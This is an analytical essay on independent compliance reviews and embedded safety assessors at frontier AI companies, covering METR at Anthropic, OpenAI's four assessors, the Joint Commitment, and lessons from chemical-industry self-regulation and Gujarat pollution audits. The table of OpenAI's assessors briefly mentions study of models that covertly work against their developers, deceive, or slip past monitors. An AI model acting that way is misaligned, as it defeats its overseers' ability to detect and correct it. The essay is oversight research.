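*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies let an independent outsider check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance for doing them. The paper covers voluntary reviews and describes three versions, from less to more ambitious.

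| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| What they see | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also records of procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What they check against | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
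| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What the company delays if it fails | Nothing | Certain actions, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in more key areas |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The proposal combines different types of firm because none has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. METR, Apollo and similar firms know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the proposal was written.

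The evidence a reviewer sees determines what the review can find. A reviewer who saw only an organisation chart might learn that a company has a safety officer, but would have to trust the company about what happened in practice. Approval emails would show whether the officer signed off on a launch, and interviews might reveal that nobody expected the officer to refuse. System logs could show whether the safeguards were running on launch day.

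Before the review, the company or a firm it hires can translate the framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give sample controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release, including two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can test almost nothing in Google DeepMind's promise that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", but these controls would add the missing owner and dates.

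A reviewer would normally test a random sample of controls. If a company has 50 and 5 of them don't work, a reviewer who tests 10 misses every failure only if all 5 are among the 40 untested ones. The chance of that is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 31%

so the reviewer has a 69% chance of finding at least one. Testing 20 raises the chance to 93%. But a larger sample cannot make up for weak controls, and a company that helps to write its own controls has the same reason to choose easy ones as it has to write a loose framework.

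Homewood and colleagues think the two less demanding approaches are feasible for a leading company's first review. A company that took the minimalist option throughout could show an accounting firm its organisation charts, announce that a review had taken place and launch its model on schedule, whatever the firm had found. That would be very close to symbolic compliance. The more ambitious option is a much better starting point, because a public result and a possible delay give the company reasons to fix what the reviewer finds.

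### Leaks, costs and lenient reviewers

A reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights could leak that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study finding that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count doesn't show how risky a review is, because it covers many kinds of outside firm and there is no total number of engagements to compare it with. A company can reduce the risk by recording which files a reviewer opens, limiting each person's access and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviewers take precautions too. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who use codenames.

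Reviews also require money and time. Fees rise with the length of the work, lawyers oversee disclosures, and staff sit for interviews. Some of these demands are the same regardless of company size, so they are harder for small companies to meet.

A reviewer may be lenient to keep a client, especially if it also sells the client other services. Employees may stay quiet because they fear retaliation or because a delayed launch could reduce the value of their shares. Lawyers give them another reason to stay quiet, since a record that the company knew about a danger and did little could help prove negligence in court. Anonymous surveys and private interviews would reduce the fear of retaliation, but not the shared financial interest in launching.

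Trustworthy reviews of each AI company could help the companies judge one another's safeguards. OpenAI has to make that judgment about a rival before it uses its competitor clause to loosen its own safeguards, and the reviews would replace some of the guesswork.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), their role would include verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, so the promise covered compliance review as well as model testing.

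Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

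On 5 November METR published two assessments based on extensive access to Anthropic's private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. That verdict did not concern its existing models, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

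The companion report shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason in a report about how to do AI research faster, but readers cannot examine the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

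METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

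Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR published a less favourable verdict than Anthropic's, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors embedded in banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

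### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports |
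| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also its monitors | Not yet specified in OpenAI's outline of the work |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A report covering released models only |

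Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot there lasts six weeks, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

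Critics focused on the assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

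Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also hide directive ambiguity, because an employee who says "nobody knows who can stop a launch" may be describing a problem that no document records.

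OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce's complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review the leadership's decisions. This may have more effect than a redacted public report if the committee acts on the findings, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

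*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also set out principles for assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a missed deadline or an unassigned duty.

None of the four tasks is to review whether OpenAI follows its safety frameworks, so none covers the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI never assigned its new models the risk tiers it had promised. An assessor might still find out whether the complaint is true while doing other work.

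### The Joint Commitment

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The four-point commitment calls for independent audits, internal controls to monitor models, and an independent board-level committee to review progress reports on those controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

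The commitment's requirements for outside assessment are broad, and the companies have implemented them differently. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it mentioned what appears to be the same agreement, calling it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, though he thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's own promise.

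| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Agreed separately for each task | Left largely to each company |
| Scope | Risk assessments; Amodei also promised checks on commitments | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Broad assessment of models and controls |
| Publication | METR publishes without a veto | Assessors write their own reports, with limits on some subjects | No common right to publish announced |
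| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose the effect | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can disclose the effect | No common rule announced |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since the access is voluntary | Apollo's and Transluce's terms expire unless OpenAI agrees to more | Any signatory can stop without a legal penalty under the pledge |

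The Joint Commitment has the most signatories and the vaguest terms, like the Seoul promises before it. It does at least make a board-level committee responsible for reviewing the controls. A House bill that OpenAI supports would go further by requiring embedded evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

### Whether companies act on the findings

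An outside evaluation has little effect if the company ignores it. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues extracted 1,120 findings from these reports and classified 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

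Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

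The requirement for attribution makes the study a strong test of accountability but a weak test of behaviour. A company that quietly fixed a flaw after reading a report would count as not having responded. The share of findings with a documented response is

share that led to a fix × share of those fixes that the company announced and attributed

and for these findings it equals 25 / 179, or about 14%. If companies announced and attributed every fix, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they did so for only a quarter of their fixes, they fixed about 56%. The study cannot distinguish these cases, but a member of the public cannot either, and that is a real failure of a system meant to provide reassurance.

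OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models. There are also signs that outside review has influenced Anthropic. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected the company to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Revising a report is a limited response, because it changes how a company describes a risk but not necessarily what it does about the risk.

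Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants mandatory fixes and a "clear allocation of responsibilities", without which evaluation could become a box-ticking exercise. A compliance review likewise needs someone at the company to receive each finding and a deadline for responding.

### Responsible Care and India's pollution auditors

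The chemical industry tried self-regulation long before AI companies did. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies developed a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association required its members to adopt the programme's codes on pollution, safety and community relations. At first the programme had no independent certification and no explicit penalties for members that did little to implement the codes.

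Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that roughly 3,600 American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Members of the programme did not improve faster than other companies, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

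Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for companies' choice to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. An accident can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. The programme may have helped companies do what already served their interests. If AI frameworks work the same way, companies would implement security against theft of their models more thoroughly than a pause that benefits everyone else.

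The trade association began requiring independent certification in the 2000s, after the years these studies cover, so they cannot show whether it helped. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, gives clearer evidence about outside checks. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

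The researchers randomly assigned some of 473 plants to a new audit system. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers chose which auditor went to which plant, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. Both groups already had outside auditors, so their presence alone does not explain the difference in results. AI companies currently choose their own assessors. Refusing payment removes one of the pressures on Transluce, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite it back. Goodfire's position is more awkward because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Gujarat's auditors also had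 a numerical limit to measure against, which many AI commitments lack.

### What a reviewer can settle

How much a reviewer can reduce ambiguity depends on where the ambiguity is. The examples below assume the reviewer can read internal records and interview staff.

| Problem in the commitment | What the reviewer can establish | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | Whether anyone at the company has the job, and what authority they have | Who ought to have it |
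| Missed calendar date | When the company finished the work | Usually nothing |
| Deadline tied to an event | When training or internal use began | What counts as the event, if the wording is loose |
| Optional wording, such as "may" | Whether the company took the action | Whether it had to |
| Competing goals | Which goal the company put first in past launches | Which it should put first next time |
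| Threshold with no test | That no test exists, and how staff made the decision | Whether the model crossed the threshold |

A compliance review is best suited to finding commitments that lack an owner or a deadline. At OpenAI, for example, a reviewer could have checked how much compute safety teams received and whether anyone was responsible for supplying it, but could not have determined which interpretation of the company's 20% compute promise was right.

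Embedded technical assessors can help more with evaluative ambiguity. They can run a better test, or show that an existing one misses the behaviour it is meant to detect, as Transluce's pilot might. But they cannot settle what "significantly help" means by measurement. METR had extensive private data, but its judgement on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold was still only "plausible".

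A reviewer assessing a vague commitment can report that compliance is impossible to determine, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and list the clauses that need clearer wording. This is more useful than a pass, because almost any behaviour can satisfy a loose enough promise. It also creates a public record of the unclear clauses, whether or not the company then fixes them.

To resolve disputes over what a framework means, a reviewer needs the authority to interpret it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, access to records alone would not have settled which reading of the clause was right. If OpenAI had given a reviewer final authority to interpret the clause, the company could have asked for a ruling before testing began, when neither side knew which reading would delay the launch.

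That would give a private organisation real power over a product worth billions of dollars, and the organisation could be wrong. A company could limit this power by letting its board overrule an interpretation, provided it published the ruling and its reasons before release. The reviewer would also need a fixed term, so the company could not dismiss it for an inconvenient answer.
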